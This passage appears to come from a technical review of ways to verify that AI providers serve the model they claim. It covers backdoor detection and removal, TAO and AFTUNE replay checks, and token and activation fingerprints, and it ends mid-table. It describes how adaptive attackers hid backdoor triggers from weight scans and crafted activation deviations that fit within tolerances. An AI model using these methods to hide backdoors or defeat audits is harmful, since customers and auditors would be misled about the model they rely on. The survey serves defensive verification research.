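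A second theorem covers a verifier with a fixed list of test prompts. If the attacker picks the trigger at random from many variants, for example by adding typos or putting an unrelated sentence in front, the same kind of bound limits the chance that any given test prompt sets it off. The bound now depends on the dimension of the variants, which the attacker controls. The verifier's chance of setting off the trigger grows at most in proportion to the length of the list.

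The experiments used Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba 1.4B, which is not a transformer. Sutton and colleagues made 1,000 edits from each of two sets of factual prompts, one edit at a time. In the middle and later layers, almost no other prompt in the set activated the edited neuron. In early layers, where the intrinsic dimension is low, other prompts activated it more often.

Unlike the signature backdoor, these edits affect other outputs. Each edit overwrites an existing neuron, and losing it slightly changes the model's predictions on ordinary prompts. In later layers, this loss explained most of the measured change. Strictly comparing logits with the original model's might therefore detect an edit that comparing finished texts would miss, though the size of such shifts is a question for the experiments on edited weights.

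### Why a tighter tolerance does not help

The signature backdoor produces no difference on the inputs a verifier can test, so tightening the tolerance would not expose it. The backdoored model would pass even a bit-for-bit comparison on a million sampled requests, but a hash check against a trusted original would reveal the change.

How well replay can detect a hidden change depends on when the change was made. Suppose the provider commits to the original model and then serves an altered one. Replaying an ordinary request does not reveal the change, but replaying a triggered request with the committed weights gives a completely different answer, which the verifier would detect even with a loose tolerance. The verifier then has to sample at least one triggered request, and its chance of doing so depends on the number of replays.

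If the model was changed before the commitment, as in the tampering that Möller and colleagues consider, replay reproduces every answer, including the triggered ones, so neither more samples nor a smaller tolerance will reveal the change. The verifier needs an earlier version of the model from someone it trusts, but there may not be one if the provider trained the model itself.

Two models can differ even if their outputs agree on every possible input. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a neural network into another of similar size that computes exactly the same function but does not change under gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights, whatever the training goal. No output test can distinguish the two networks, but a customer who tried to fine-tune the converted one, perhaps to remove a suspected backdoor, would get back exactly the model they started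 with.

### Searching for a backdoor

The undetectability theorems assume an attacker who writes the weights or controls the random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only mislabel training examples cannot achieve the same secrecy. For such a backdoor to work on new inputs, ordinary training must have learned the trigger rule from the labelled examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training.

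Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on the number in one secret position, the attacker's models recognised triggers with 86 to 94 percent accuracy after training on 10,000 of them, and the defender's models reached 85 to 93 percent. When the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sides' models stayed at about 50 percent accuracy, which is chance.

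The defender in this proof starts with representative examples of the trigger, which are hard to get in practice. One approach is to let the suspect model write freely and hope that it repeats poisoned training text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this on a model with a planted backdoor about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

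Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts a trusted base model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token. The raw scores are almost useless because any fine-tuning amplifies many of the same tokens, and scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its usual score across a few clean fine-tuned models and reports the token that stands out most. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, that token was part of the real trigger phrase.

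Attackers who knew the method could defeat it. Some kept the backdoor out of the layers that Khilar scans and filled those layers with harmless-looking changes, which reduced recovery to 0 of 16. Others trained the model to keep the trigger's score low, which reduced recovery from 2 of 2 to 0 of 2 at every strength tried, while the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy stayed the same. The trigger still ranked first in some part of each of these models, so a better way of combining the scores might recover it. All this evidence comes from small models and one artificial task about capital cities. Khilar accepts that the undetectability theorems limit the method, since anyone who can recover a trigger has detected the backdoor.

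### Catching or removing a backdoor without finding it

A company running a model from an outside supplier can watch for a backdoor activating. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) does this with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up language models in which a small draft model proposes tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. The acceptance rate measures how far the two models agree. When a trigger makes the large model depart from its normal behaviour, a clean draft model does not change with it, so the rate usually falls.

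Wen and colleagues prove that the expected fall is at least the shift the backdoor causes minus twice the normal disagreement between the two models. A backdoor with a large effect is therefore hard to hide, but the proof guarantees nothing when the effect is smaller than twice the normal disagreement. The method also needs a draft model that the operator trusts, such as a public one with a verified hash. It doesn't help a customer whose provider is dishonest, because the provider keeps the acceptance records.

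In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) remove backdoors without detecting them. Their example is a program that adds numbers correctly on most inputs but fails on some. To compute x + y, the user asks the program for x + u and y − u, where u is random, and adds the two results. The program never sees the original question, so an attacker who corrupted that input gains nothing. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely.

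This differs from the better-known defence of averaging a model's answers over small random changes to the input. An attacker can defeat averaging by corrupting the model's answers to all nearby inputs, whereas the random questions here are spread over the full range of normal inputs. The proofs require no trust in the model, but they require the correct answers to follow a simple pattern, such as a function close to linear or polynomial. Nobody knows of such a pattern for the answers of a general-purpose language model.

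## Experiments that alter intermediate results within the allowed error

A provider can run exactly the weights it committed to and still change an answer by altering the activations along the way. Rounding analysis suggests that a deviation aimed at the logit margin shifts it far more than honest noise of the same size. Whether that shift would change a particular model's answers depends on how wide the tolerance band is and how far the top answer leads its rivals, and researchers have to measure both. Two systems from 2026, TAO and AFTUNE, come with such measurements because their designers attacked their own checks.

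### How TAO checks a run

Yao and colleagues built TAO for models with public weights that run in FP32. The model's owner publishes the hashes of the weights and the list of operations, along with a set of tolerances for every operation. Nobody can change the tolerances once a dispute has begun.

To set the limits, Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs through each model on four types of Nvidia GPU (the RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100). For every operation, they compared the results number by number between each pair of GPUs and recorded the size of the difference at 22 percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th, which is the largest difference. For each percentile, they took the highest value across all inputs and GPU pairs and multiplied it by three. They did this for both absolute differences and differences relative to the size of the number, which gives 44 limits per operation.

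Multiple limits therefore constrain a provider more than a single one would. If the only limit were the largest honest difference, a provider could change every number by that much. TAO's limits allow only about one number in a hundred to change that much, and half of all the numbers must change by less than three times the median honest difference.

In normal use, the settings that TAO requires slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3 percent. When a challenger opens a dispute, the provider splits the list of operations into consecutive pieces and posts hashes of each piece's inputs and outputs. The challenger recomputes the pieces and names the first one whose output exceeds a limit. This means the challenger accepts every earlier piece, so both sides agree on the disputed piece's inputs. They repeat the process on that piece until a single operation remains, such as one matrix multiplication. The models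 that Yao and colleagues tested have between 1,000 and 5,000 operations, and halving the disputed piece each time took 11 to 13 rounds. Over a whole dispute, the challenger did 0.39 to 1.24 times the computation of one ordinary run.

The last operation goes first to the rounding-bound test, and a provider that fails it loses its deposit. If the test is inconclusive, the operation goes to the committee. Each randomly chosen member reruns it and votes on whether the provider's result is within the measured limits, so this step relies on most of the committee being honest.

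The committee could probably use tighter limits than the published ones. Yao and colleagues measured honest noise over complete runs, where differences from earlier operations carry over into later ones. The committee recomputes a single operation from inputs that both sides accept, so honest noise should be smaller.

### Attacking TAO's limits

Yao and colleagues then acted as a dishonest provider who could alter intermediate results but not the weights or the list of operations. This attacker knows the weights, the input, every limit and how a dispute divides the model, but has no influence over the committee. They used a gradient-guided search to push the model toward a chosen wrong answer while keeping every deviation within the limits.

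They attacked three models: BERT-large, which sorted encyclopedia entries into categories; ResNet-152, which classified photographs; and Qwen3-8B, which predicted the next token of web text. For each input, they ranked the wrong answers by logit margin, split the ranking into five equal groups and drew one target at random from each. This gave 2,500 targets from 500 inputs for the rounding bounds, and 1,250 targets from 250 inputs for the measured limits.

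The table covers the easiest group, whose targets had the smallest margins. Each cell gives the attack success rate and, in brackets, the average share of the margin closed by failed attempts.

| Model | Worst-case bounds | Probabilistic bounds | Measured limits | Measured limits, loosened threefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 58.6% (94%) | 0% (8.9%) | 0% (0.3%) | 0% (0.8%) |
| ResNet-152 | 0% (34%) | 0% (6.7%) | 0% (4.0%) | 0% (12%) |
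| Qwen3-8B | 12.6% (98%) | 2.4% (40%) | 0% (4.2%) | 0% (11%) |

Worst-case bounds were far too loose for the two language models. Even in the hardest group, the attacker succeeded on 14.6 percent of targets for BERT-large and 8.2 percent for Qwen3-8B. Some runs counted as failures probably ended in near-ties, because the search stopped when the margin stalled at no more than a thousandth of its starting size. The attacker moved Qwen3-8B's margins more than twice as far as BERT-large's but succeeded less often, because the targets for Qwen3-8B started about twice as far behind.

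The probabilistic bounds stopped every attack on BERT-large, but attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded for 12 of the 500 easiest targets. Yao and colleagues also tried halving these bounds. For BERT-large, failed attempts then closed about half as much of the margin as before. For Qwen3-8B, the success rate fell below 1 percent in every group, but failed attempts in the easiest group still closed 31 percent of the margin, down from 40 percent. This is a reduction of only about a fifth, so when the bounds are this wide, a verifier cannot assume that tightening them will reduce an attacker's progress proportionally.

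No attack succeeded under the measured limits on any model or in any group. With the limits loosened threefold, failed attempts closed up to 12 percent of the margin for ResNet-152 and 11 percent for Qwen3-8B, slightly more than the 10 percent given in the paper's discussion. For ResNet-152, doubling the measured limits was enough to give the attacker more room than the probabilistic bounds did.

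The paper uses the same symbol for the safety factor of three in the published limits and for the threefold loosening in this test. It is therefore also unclear whether the loosest setting is three times the limits TAO would enforce or equal to them.

### What the zero leaves open

The attack failed in all 1,250 attempts, but this does not prove that the verification is safe. By the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.24 percent at 95 percent confidence. That bound applies only to this search and to targets drawn in the same way.

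The choice of targets matters a great deal for Qwen3-8B. In the easiest group, the nearest fifth of the whole vocabulary, a shift of 0.77 logits closed 4.2 percent of the margin, so the average margin was about 18 logits. A gap between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the tokens' probabilities, so the model gave the average target a probability tens of millions of times lower than that of its first choice. The margin is this large because few of the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary are plausible continuations of a given text.

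In ordinary text, the most likely token is often only two or three times as likely as the runner-up. A shift of 0.77 logits is enough to reverse a ratio of about 2, and the 2.05 logits that the attacker gained under the loosened limits would reverse a ratio of nearly 8. If the attacker can move the runner-up about as far as it moved these distant targets, it could replace the top token wherever the two probabilities were close. Yao and colleagues did not test runner-up tokens separately, so their result of zero does not rule this out.

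Their rule for breaking near-ties would help only if the parties defined near-ties broadly enough to include such gaps. The experiment also covered only one token per text, whereas in a longer answer every later token depends on the one the provider changed.

Random faults are an even weaker test. Chen and colleagues use a trusted processor to check an untrusted GPU's attention calculations, with the tolerance set at twice the largest honest error. They corrupted the GPU's results in 1,000 trials for each of four checks and caught every corruption, with no false alarms in as many clean trials. But they chose at random which numbers to corrupt and in which direction, and moved each number by at least 0.01. The trials show that the checks catch a malfunctioning GPU, but not what a provider could do with deviations chosen to fit inside the tolerance.

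### How AFTUNE replays part of a model

TAO requires verifiers to have the model's weights. AFTUNE, the system in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, is for customers of proprietary models, who never see the weights, so the replay runs on the provider's premises inside a trusted execution environment. This is a protected part of a processor that the machine's owner cannot tamper with and that signs a statement of which program it ran. In the tests it had 16 gigabytes of memory, too little for a large language model, so AFTUNE replays the model a few layers at a time.

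The provider divides the model's layers into blocks. While answering a request, it saves the activations at each border between blocks and sends the customer their hashes. The customer later picks one or more blocks to audit. For each, the secure processor loads the weights and saved activations, confirms that they match the hashes, and recomputes the block's output from its saved input. The audit fails if the relative L2 distance between the recomputed and saved outputs exceeds a threshold, and the customer learns only whether the audit passed or failed.

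The hashes come from the provider, which may be lying, so the check relies on each block's output being the next block's input. If the provider saves a false value between two blocks, replaying the earlier block will expose it, provided the difference is large enough. The chain starts from two things the provider cannot change afterwards, the customer's input and a hash of the base model that the provider published before the contract.

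A customer who audits only some of the blocks may miss an altered one. But the provider must send its hashes before it learns which blocks the customer will pick, so it cannot choose to alter only the unaudited ones. Recording the activations added 4 to 15 percent to the response time of the two language models tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, and used up to 4 megabytes per request. Replaying a block took 6 to 27 seconds.

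### The smallest deviation that works

Yao and colleagues fixed the tolerance and asked whether an attacker could change the answer within it. AFTUNE instead searched for the smallest deviation that changed a model's answer and compared its size with the noise in honest runs. The attacker could alter the activations at every border at once, and aimed either for any wrong answer or for a specific one. The experiments covered the two language models and two image models, DINOv2-Giant and ViT-Large.

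In BF16, the smallest effective deviations were often within or near honest noise, so a threshold strict enough to catch them would also have rejected many honest runs. Moving to FP32 cut honest noise by three to four orders of magnitude, leaving a clear gap between the noise and these deviations in every configuration. A 64-bit format reduced the noise further than the check required.

FP32 made this difference because it reduces the numerical differences between honest runs without making it any harder to change the model's output. The verifier benefits only if the provider also serves in FP32, because replaying a BF16 run in FP32 does not remove the rounding error from the original run.

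Longer blocks both help and hinder the attacker. They let more rounding error build up during replay, so the verifier must allow a wider error band. But they also leave fewer borders at which the attacker can add deviations, so each deviation has to be larger.

The BF16 result is stronger evidence than the FP32 one, because in BF16 the researchers found deviations that worked, whereas in FP32 they only failed to find any small enough to hide. The FP32 margin is reassuring, since a better search would have to shrink the deviations by orders of magnitude, but it doesn't guarantee that no such deviations exist.

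### Does a provider have time to cheat?

The AFTUNE paper describes a practical obstacle, though not a security guarantee, that gives some protection to customers whose providers use BF16. To find an effective deviation, a provider has to run a search for each request, and customers expect answers within seconds. A request to Llama-3.1-8B took about a third of a second in the tests, so a search that repeated the whole request 50 times would take 17 seconds, plus the time needed to compute gradients.

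The obstacle is real for a provider that wants to alter a large share of live chat traffic, but it is much weaker in other cases. Many customers send large jobs to run overnight, and reasoning models can take minutes to answer, which leaves time for a search. If a customer sends the same request regularly, the provider can do the search in advance. A provider can also shorten the search by confining it to the later layers, where most of the smallest effective deviations were found, so that it doesn't have to rerun the earlier ones.

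A verifier can strengthen the argument by requiring the hashes to arrive with the answer, within the usual response time, so that the provider cannot compute the deviation afterwards.

Yao and colleagues make a similar assumption about money. Their system deters cheating that saves money, such as running a smaller model, with a penalty that must exceed the savings divided by the chance of being caught. If verifiers check 5 percent of runs, the penalty must be more than 20 times the savings. They assume that carefully altering activations would cost a provider far more in computation than the customer's fee, so nobody would bother. This is reasonable for a provider whose only aim is to save money, since it would be doing more work than an honest one. But it leaves out whatever the provider might earn from the altered answer. Their introduction gives an example in which a service manipulates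 its results so that advertisements appear beside the wrong products.

### A conflicting result

In *The Blind Spots of Detection*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026) reported in November that deviations no larger than the differences between honest runs on two types of GPU could disrupt the answers of a language model spread across several machines. Four activation checks, including TAO's, seldom identified the machine responsible. Yao and colleagues, by contrast, were never able to change an answer while staying within the error limits they had measured.

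Precision is the most likely reason the results differ. Yao and colleagues ran everything in FP32, whereas the models in the later study ran in BF16. Of the three groups, only AFTUNE's compared both formats on the same models. Its BF16 results agree with those of Shi and colleagues, and its FP32 results agree with TAO's. But precision cannot be the whole explanation, because the checks performed very differently on the three models in the November study, which all ran in BF16.

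Part of that variation comes from what each check measures. Shi and colleagues limited only the overall length of the deviation, which AFTUNE also checks. TAO's percentiles capture both the size of the differences and their distribution. In Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT, honest noise is very uneven: 1 percent of the positions in a layer account for about 87 percent of the squared difference between two GPUs. The limits for the remaining positions are therefore strict, and a deviation of acceptable length will exceed them if it is spread more evenly. TAO's test caught every altered run of this model and, in the main experiment, traced each one to the right machine. The noise in the other two models was more evenly spread, and TAO's test never traced an altered run of either one to its source.

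Where results are checked also matters. TAO compares the results of every operation, and its disputes end with one operation whose inputs both sides accept. Shi and colleagues wrote their own version of TAO's test and applied it at the borders between machines. This comparison is coarser and can make the wrong machine appear to be at fault. If a dishonest machine adds a small deviation early on, honest machines further along may amplify it until one of them seems responsible. Shi and colleagues suggest checking each machine's work from the input it actually received. This would protect the honest machines, but the first deviation would still pass if it fell within the tolerance.

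For a customer with a single provider, much of this problem disappears because there is only one party to blame. The customer only needs the check to detect that something is wrong, and TAO's test did this better than the main finding suggests. It rejected nearly all of the altered runs for two of the three models, but only about half for Muse-Glimmer-30B.

Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) argue in *TensorCommitments* that fingerprints of the last layer, such as TOPLOC's, miss changes in early layers that barely change the final activations. Their method instead audits selected layers throughout the model. They report that it detected 12 percent more attacks than TOPLOC when they added noise to the model, and 48 percent more when they tampered with the prompt. However, they were comparing their own method with a rival, and random noise is an easier test than a deviation that a provider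 has designed to escape notice.

Because of these differences, the three groups' results do not directly contradict each other. To settle the matter, an experiment would need to attack TAO's complete check, with its limits on every operation, in both FP32 and BF16, on the same models and with plausible second-choice tokens among the targets.

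## Experiments that serve a cheaper model under token and logit checks

Altering activations takes extra work, so a provider that wants to save money will more likely store the model with fewer bits or answer with a smaller model, and hope that the results stay within the tolerance. These changes cause small deviations throughout the replies rather than targeting a particular answer, so a verifier can add up the evidence until it outweighs the noise from honest computation. How much evidence that takes depends on what the verifier compares and how closely its hardware matches the provider's.

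### Scoring one token

Karvonen and colleagues designed Token-DiFR, a seeded check in which the verifier adds the provider's random numbers to its own logits and scores each token by how far its total falls below the highest total. Most serving software shortlists the most likely tokens, then draws the random numbers from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, so that each shortlisted token is chosen in proportion to the probability the model gave it.

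Suppose that the text so far is "The weather today is", the temperature is 1, and the verifier gets these (invented) values:

| Token | Verifier's logit | Random number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 12.0 | −0.3 | 11.7 |
| warm | 11.2 | 0.6 | 11.8 |
| mild | 9.5 | 0.9 | 10.4 |

The verifier would have picked "warm". If the provider also returned "warm", the score for this position is 0. If it returned "cold", the score is 11.8 − 11.7 = 0.1, which rounding could easily explain. If it returned "mild", the score is 1.4, and rounding would have to shift the logits of "warm" and "mild" by 1.4 relative to each other.

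In honest runs of Qwen3-8B, only about one token in a thousand scored above 0.2. When the provider ran a copy with 4-bit weights, about one in a hundred scored above 1.4. A single large score is weak evidence, so the verifier averages over many tokens. A few extreme scores could dominate that average, and a token that isn't on the verifier's shortlist gets an infinite score. Karvonen and colleagues therefore cap every score, usually at the level that one honest token in a thousand exceeds. In some of their tests, choosing the right cap cut the number of tokens needed more than fivefold.

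### How many tokens the verifier needs

The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model answered 2,000 chat prompts with up to 512 tokens, giving up to about a million tokens per configuration. The reference configuration ran in BF16 on an Nvidia H200. The honest variations used a different chip, split the model across four GPUs, or replaced the serving software. The dishonest variations stored the weights in 4 bits, stored the KV cache (the attention results that the model keeps for earlier tokens) in 8 bits, raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, or used the wrong seed. The thresholds were set on half of the data and tested on the other half.

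Karvonen and colleagues report results mainly as AUC, a measure of how well a test separates honest from dishonest runs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from 300 tokens. Detecting an 8-bit cache usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

The numbers differ because the two changes raise the average score by different amounts relative to its spread. Honest runs averaged close to zero, while the 4-bit copy of Qwen3-8B averaged 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.27. Over 300 tokens, the standard error is 0.27/√300, or about 0.016, so the 4-bit copy's average is about three standard errors above zero. The 8-bit cache averaged only 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and needs about 1,000 tokens to reach the same separation.

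The 0.999 figure is for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, and it covers every possible threshold, including ones that would flag many honest runs. If the verifier uses only thresholds that flag fewer than 1 percent of honest batches, the AUC drops to 0.977 at 300 tokens and reaches 1 at about 1,000. For the 8-bit cache, the restricted AUC is 0.59 at 300 tokens, 0.93 at 3,000 and 1 at 10,000, so a verifier with a single short answer can tell almost nothing about whether an 8-bit cache produced it. The check works on a provider's output as a whole because a provider that uses a cheaper setup usually uses it for many requests.

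### Honest runs that look like cheating

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the share of matching tokens in honest runs varied widely around the overall figure of 98 percent. The verifier in these runs always used one H200 and the vLLM serving software.

| Provider's setup (Qwen3-30B-A3B) | Tokens that match | Average score | Tokens outside the verifier's shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, same as the verifier | 99.9% | under 0.01 | 0.01% |
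| Honest, four H200s | 98% | under 0.01 | 0.11% |
| Honest, one A100 | 97% | 0.02 | 0.11% |
| Honest, Hugging Face software | 95% | 0.06 | 0.24% |
| 8-bit weights | 97% | 0.01 | 0.27% |
| 8-bit cache | 96% | 0.02 | 0.40% |
| 4-bit weights | 93% | 0.05 | 1.14% |

An honest run on an A100 scored about as badly as either of the 8-bit copies. Karvonen and colleagues compare the Hugging Face run to an 8-bit cache, but the run's average score was about three times the cache's and higher than the 4-bit copy's. The 4-bit copy probably remained detectable because it chose tokens outside the verifier's shortlist almost five times as often as the Hugging Face run, and each of these tokens receives the maximum score.

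These differences explain why pooling honest runs made the smallest changes hard to detect. Karvonen and colleagues first added the A100 runs and those split across four GPUs to the H200 baseline. The AUC for a temperature of 1.1 was then 0.77 even with 10,000 tokens, and detection was no better than chance at false positive rates below 1 percent. Adding the Hugging Face runs also made the 8-bit cache hard to detect. The 4-bit weights and the wrong seed stayed easy to detect throughout.

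The two smaller models showed almost none of this. About 99 percent of their tokens matched in every honest setup, and pooling the setups barely affected detection. Karvonen and colleagues could not tell whether the noise in the larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, came from its design or from the serving software. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so a small rounding difference could send a token through a different sub-network. The experiments did not isolate this effect.

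A verifier can avoid a wide band by asking which chip and software the provider used and replaying on the same kind. A provider gains little by lying about this, because running on an undeclared chip only raises its own scores. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an alternative that is simpler to operate, in which the verifier keeps one reference setup, makes a controlled change to it, such as an 8-bit cache, and accepts anything that deviates no more than that. The verifier then doesn't have to test every chip, but providers can save resources by making the same change, or any other change with a similar effect on the scores.

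### A substitute adjusted to match the average

A verifier without the seed can still measure cross-entropy, which is how improbable the returned tokens are, on average, under the real model. A quantized copy usually has a higher cross-entropy because it picks slightly less probable tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 0.50 in honest runs and 0.56 with 4-bit weights. This check typically needs five to ten times as many tokens as Token-DiFR to detect quantization.

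The cross-entropy check also has a weakness that more tokens cannot fix. Karvonen and colleagues let the provider adjust the substitute's temperature until its average cross-entropy matched the real model's. The check then did little better than chance on both 4-bit weights and an 8-bit cache, while Token-DiFR still detected them. Many texts have the same average cross-entropy, but a fixed seed usually leaves only one correct token at each position, and at most two or three plausible ones. Lowering the temperature does not restore the tokens that the seed requires. For the 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the average score of the tokens on the verifier's shortlist from 0.04 to 0.05.

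Cross-entropy still better detected the temperature change that Token-DiFR missed in the pooled setting, because a higher temperature makes the text less probable. Token-DiFR also detected a simulated sampling fault better when it checked for rare, large gaps instead of the average gap. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend running several tests on the same tokens, which takes little extra computation once the verifier has the logits.

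Token-DiFR needs the provider to accept a seed and disclose its sampling procedure, except at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most likely token. Karvonen and colleagues note that a verifier can test any public model at temperature zero without the provider's help. But a dishonest provider could serve the real model only for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest.

Without the seed, a model change is harder to detect from the text alone, especially for small models. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, a simple text classifier separated an 8-bit copy of Llama 3 70B from the original with an AUC of 0.99, but scored 0.45 on the 8B version, which is no better than guessing. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes a check on summaries that the provider releases, which also did worst on the smallest model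 tested. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, it flagged an 8-bit copy of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters in 11 percent of cases on mathematics, 4 percent on code and 45 percent on general text. For larger models, it often flagged nearly all cases.

### Fingerprints of the activations

A verifier that compares activations gets evidence at every position, even where the tokens match, so it needs far fewer tokens than one that compares only tokens. But the provider must record a fingerprint of its activations and send it with the answer.

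TOPLOC, which fingerprints the largest activations in the last layer, easily detects large changes. Ong and colleagues tested it on several combinations of GPUs and attention software, and honest runs disagreed on at most 28 of the 128 exponents, below the limit of 38. At least 67 disagreed when they added a hidden instruction to the prompt, even a short one to praise tacos, and at least 125 disagreed when they used a different model.

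Changes in precision are harder to detect. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and BF16 inference, and they expect to tell the two apart reliably only if the provider and verifier use the same hardware and attention software. They did not test a compressed cache. A provider who promises FP32 but runs in BF16 will pass if the verifier also replays in BF16, but replaying in FP32 exposed every such run.

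Karvonen and colleagues replaced the list of largest activations with a random projection. Provider and verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix P, which has far fewer rows than there are activations. The provider multiplies its activations a by P and sends the short result. The verifier does the same with its own activations â and measures the distance

d = |P·a − P·â|.

Random projections approximately preserve distances, so d is small when the two sets of activations agree. This method, Activation-DiFR, detected 4-bit weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B from two tokens and an 8-bit cache from about 16 tokens, both with an AUC above 0.999.

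Detection takes a larger fingerprint when the provider and verifier use different hardware. To detect an 8-bit cache in Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC of 0.999, using a window of 32 tokens, Activation-DiFR needed 0.28 bytes per token when both ran on an H200. When the provider used an A100, it needed 7.25 bytes, about 26 times as much. TOPLOC's requirement rose from 0.56 bytes to 32.

Where the verifier checks also matters. Song ran cheaper versions of the small model Qwen3-0.6B and measured the share of operations, weighted by compute, that fell outside the permitted rounding. With simulated 8-bit weights, Song found failures in 68 percent of the computation when checking every matrix multiplication, and that 68 percent was all of the work the change affected. Checking only the values passed between layers found failures in 3 percent, probably because the larger allowance for a whole layer hides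 errors in its individual multiplications. A completely different model failed at every layer, so checking between layers is enough to catch a crude substitution but not a lower-precision number format. Song used only six prompts and did not test a quantized cache.

### What fingerprints cannot show

An activation fingerprint does not show that the real model wrote the text. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests at a false positive rate below 1 percent, Activation-DiFR was no better than chance at detecting a wrong seed or a temperature of 1.1, because neither changes the activations for a given text.

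A provider could therefore write the answer with a cheaper model and fingerprint it with the real one. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this removes the reason to cheat, because the provider still has to run the real model. The argument is only partly right, because the provider gets the same three- to fivefold speed-up from processing finished text as the verifier does. If a small model needs a tenth of the real model's compute, the two steps together take between 30 and 43 percent of the compute of an honest run, which is still a large saving. A copy of the real model that needs half the compute saves much less, since the total comes to between 70 and 83 percent, and the provider must keep both versions in memory.

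Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC cannot detect this. Token-DiFR can, at least in principle, because a small model's text would often differ from the tokens the seed requires. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend using the two checks together where the stakes are high.

A provider might instead train a small model to reproduce the large model's last-layer activations. Ong and colleagues consider this unlikely to work, since a model that matched those activations would effectively be as capable as the original. They make an exception for an under-trained large model, which a smaller model might be able to match. Neither group tested a substitute of this kind.

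### Checking logits on a sample of requests

Token-DiFR and activation fingerprints both need the verifier to have the model's weights. For proprietary models, *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu et al., 2026) has the provider prove its own results inside a protected processor, much as AFTUNE does. The provider publishes a hash of the full-precision model and, with each answer, a commitment to the logits it used. An auditor posing as a customer sends ordinary requests and reveals itself only after receiving the answers. The provider must then recompute the logits in FP32 and prove how far they are from the ones it committed to.

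Guo and colleagues compare token probabilities using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two models assign to any set of tokens. The check flags a request if this distance exceeds a set threshold on too many of its tokens. In honest BF16 runs of Llama 3 70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 on 0.017 percent of tokens. It exceeded 0.1 on 1.7 percent of tokens for an 8-bit version and on 11 percent for the smaller Llama 3 8B.

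At an estimated false positive rate of one request in 100,000, the check caught 1.3 to 10.3 percent of individual requests that used 8-bit arithmetic and 42 to 99 percent of those that used a smaller model of the same family. The 42 percent figure came from school mathematics problems. On factual questions, the check caught at least 95 percent of the requests that used the smaller model.

Even a low catch rate can expose a provider if enough requests are audited. The formula for replaying a random sample, 1 − (1 − p)^k, still applies, with p as the share of requests replaced multiplied by the catch rate. If a provider replaces 10 percent of requests and the catch rate is 1 percent, about 3,000 audits give a 95 percent chance of catching at least one replaced request. With a catch rate of 42 percent, about 70 audits are enough. If the provider replaces only 1 percent of requests, a 1 percent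 catch rate requires about 30,000 audits. Guo and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that a provider must cheat on at least 10 percent of requests to make it worthwhile.

The false positive rate is also less certain than the catch rates. Guo and colleagues tested only thousands of honest requests and none raised an alarm, so they estimated the rate by fitting a curve to the most extreme honest results. To protect honest providers, they tolerate up to three flagged requests in every 3,000. With this allowance, if a provider cheats on 10 percent of requests, the auditor has only about a 30 percent chance of catching it on any one day but is almost certain to catch it over a month.

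### Replacing only some of the requests

Detection is hardest for a customer who sees only text, since the provider may serve the real model most of the time and a cheaper one occasionally. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested a statistical comparison between the provider's texts and the real model's while the provider replaced a random share of its answers. At a share of 20 percent, the test did about as well as chance. Classifiers meant to recognise quantized models from their text were right about half the time, which is also chance. A later version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* concludes that software-only checks are unreliable. Tests on text need many queries and miss small changes, and the normal noise of honest serving makes tests on log-probabilities unreliable.

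Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, did better by looking for individual odd answers instead of comparing averages. Their auditor has the claimed model's weights but needs nothing from the provider except text. For each returned token, the auditor calculates the surprisal s, the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gave it. It also calculates the surprisal H that the model would expect on average at that point, and the variance σ² around that average. The score for a whole answer is

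z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²),

where both sums run over the answer's tokens. An answer that the claimed model wrote should usually score near zero, while a score above 3 means that the text is far more surprising than the model's own writing.

Honest providers use different temperatures and other settings, which shift the scores of all their answers. The auditor therefore finds the single temperature at which the batch's scores add up to zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the threshold for this count, Mei and colleagues ran the claimed model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and chose a value that honest batches would exceed at most 5 percent of the time in any configuration. For batches of 200 answers, the thresholds were between 5 and 8.

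The table gives the share of simulated 200-request audits that detected the substitution. The first number in each cell is for answers of at most 30 tokens, and the second for answers of up to 400 tokens at the provider's default settings.

| Claimed model | Substitute | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, outside provider | 9% / 19% | 33% / 69% | 73% / 98% |
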